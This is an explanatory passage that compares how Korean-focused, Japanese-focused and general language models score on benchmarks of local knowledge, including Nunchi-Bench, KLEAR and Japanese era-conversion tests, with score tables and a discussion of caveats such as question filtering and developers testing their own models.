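*Nunchi-Bench* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tests whether models know 31 Korean superstitions and can apply them. For example, many Koreans avoid seaweed soup on the day of an exam because seaweed is slippery, and slipping suggests failure. A model may be able to state this superstition and still encourage someone to cook the soup for a Korean roommate who is nervous about an exam. The benchmark includes multiple-choice questions, requests for advice, and questions that ask the model to explain a person's odd reaction.

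A response earned two points for identifying the relevant superstition, or one for mentioning only cultural differences in general. It lost a point for a wrong claim about the superstition. The table shows the scores of three large models from 2024 on the Korean questions in which the people involved were explicitly Korean.

| Task | Highest possible score | HyperCLOVA X | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
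|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 31 | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| Advice | 184 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Explanation | 248 | 129 | 189 | 182 |

HyperCLOVA X recognised about as many superstitions as the other two but was much worse at identifying when one explained a situation. When the questions left out the word "Korean", all three scored 48 points on advice, but HyperCLOVA X was still more than 40 points behind on explanation.

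EXAONE 3.0, a small Korean-focused model with 7.8 billion parameters, scored 108 on the explanation questions in the table, compared with 43 for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for Llama 3 8B. Yet its multiple-choice score in Korean was only one point higher than Qwen's. The focus on Korean apparently made the model more likely to mention a superstition unprompted. KULLM-v3, which was tuned on instructions translated from English into Korean, scored only 2 on the explanation questions, perhaps because such instructions rarely involve Korean superstitions. GPT-4 Turbo graded the written answers, and its grades agreed with people's about nine times in ten.

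Newer models still show the same gap between knowing a rule and applying it. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) took questions from a test of Korean culture and language and from national examinations for professional licences and for technical qualifications. They then used GPT-5.5 to write harder questions that require the same knowledge. For example, an original question might ask which age the alcohol law uses, while the harder version asks whether a particular woman can buy beer.

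In 78 of the 287 new questions, the model must judge whether a case meets the conditions of a single rule. In the other 209, two or more rules could apply, and the model must decide which one governs the case.

| Model | One rule | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| A.X K1 | 56.4% | 37.3% |
| Solar Open | 41.0% | 28.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.9% | 68.9% |
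| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0% | 92.3% |

The first three are Korean models from January 2026, and each scored lower than all four general models listed below them. The Korean models were not ahead on cultural material either. On competing-rule questions based on the test of culture and language, K-EXAONE scored 46.5%, compared with 72.3% for Qwen3.5 and 94.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

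The selection of questions exaggerates this gap, because Kim and colleagues started only from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had answered incorrectly and applied no such filter to the general models. But a gap remains without the filter, at least for Solar Open. Upstage itself reports that Solar Open scored 64.0% on the full set of professional licence questions, compared with 78.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Age doesn't explain the whole gap, since GLM-4.7 came out in 2025. Solar Open is about a quarter the size of Qwen3.5-397B, which may account for part of the difference between them.

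Kim and colleagues then gave the models three relevant facts with each question. On the one-rule questions, every model in the table scored at least 83.3%, so Solar Open's accuracy at least doubled. The facts may have helped partly by pointing to the rule that mattered. Even so, a model built for Korean often lacked, or failed to recall, the knowledge it needed of Korean law and professional practice. The facts helped less on questions with competing rules, where explaining how the rules relate raised scores by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points.

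### Adding local text to an existing model

Models from different companies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of local text. It is fairer to compare one model before and after further training on local text.

Saito and colleagues examined 15 Japanese models of this kind, each trained on an additional 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese. The smaller ones tended to beat English models on the Japanese tests, especially on questions about Japan and on translation into Japanese, but had no such advantage in arithmetic or programming. This would be expected if Japanese text mainly adds knowledge of Japan and of the language. However, the researchers compared groups of models, so some of the difference may come from how each developer trained its model.

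The study of Japanese eras allows a closer comparison because it tested three of its five Japanese models alongside the general models they came from. These three, all called Swallow, are versions of Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that received further training. Sasaki and colleagues found that the Swallow version of Mistral converted years between the two calendars almost perfectly, while the original did poorly. Llama 2 13B already scored over 90%, so its Swallow version had little room to improve.

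The difference was greater in arithmetic across a change of era. The English models scored close to zero, even for recent eras. Japanese models did much better, and llm-jp-3-13b, a model trained from scratch, did best. It was right 99% of the time across the change from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% across the change from Showa to Heisei. But training on Japanese text did not remove the models' preference for Western birth years.

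Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, which were in Japanese for the Japanese models and in English for the English ones. An English prompt spells an era name in Latin letters, while the model's training data may contain it mostly in Japanese characters. Giving both versions of each model the same Japanese prompts would show how much the added text contributed.

Further training can also fail to add local facts. VARCO, an adapted version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 5.3% on KoSimpleQA, the same as Llama 3.1 8B. The developer may have used too little Korean text, or text with few facts about Korea.

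The effect on reasoning is less predictable. Saito and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, one of which found that local text improved performance in mathematics or left it unchanged, while another found that it reduced performance or left it unchanged. Local text probably helps most when a model understands the language poorly, as with Arabic and Hebrew in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

### Newer Korean models

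The South Korean government's official tests don't compare Korean models with foreign ones. Seo (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the results for the four teams still in the state contest that summer. Their models averaged 13.05 points out of 15 on a Korean agency's benchmark and 9.48 out of 25 on an international one. The international benchmark may be harder, so the difference doesn't show that the models are better in Korean. Motif, the startup that the government eliminated, had the best international score, 11.9.

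Developers' own reports do compare their models with general ones. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that Naver's reasoning model beat its rivals on most Korean tests but was weaker on some English tests of common sense. Upstage gives a more detailed comparison for Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters released in July 2026. The table shows results on seven of the nine Korean tests for Solar Open 2, the first Solar Open, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model with 284 billion parameters.

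| Test | Solar Open | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean language and general knowledge (HAE-RAE) | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.1 |
| Korean culture and language (CLIcK) | 78.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| Korean law | 65.5 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| Professional licences | 64.0 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Medicine | 84.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 80.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| Office tasks | 3.4 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
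| Average of all nine tests | 67.0 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

Solar Open 2 leads narrowly on average. It is ahead on culture, law and office work, where Korean practice matters most, and slightly behind on medicine and mathematics, which vary less between countries. We would expect this pattern if its extra focus on Korean mainly added local knowledge. But most of the differences are tiny, and Upstage wrote three of the nine tests itself. On the six public tests, the averages are 83.9 and 83.6. The only closed models in the comparison were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, neither of which was its developer's strongest model.

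Solar Open 2 had a larger lead in conversation. In Upstage's blind comparison of 835 turns of Korean dialogue, it won 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash won 26.6%, with the rest tied. It did best on questions where the right response depends on Korean norms, such as how to present a disputed national issue. Tests with a single correct answer measure little of this, so they may understate what a specialised model offers. But Upstage was testing its own model, and an outside group might have chosen different conversations.

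Comparing the two versions of Solar Open also helps to separate local knowledge from reasoning. The first version, with 102 billion parameters, already matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HAE-RAE, but it was 18 points behind on competition mathematics and could hardly do office tasks. The second version has a new design, more parameters and much more training for reasoning and tool use. It nearly closed the gap in mathematics but gained only half a point on HAE-RAE. Since both versions were built for Korean, that focus can't have caused the first version's weaker results in mathematics.
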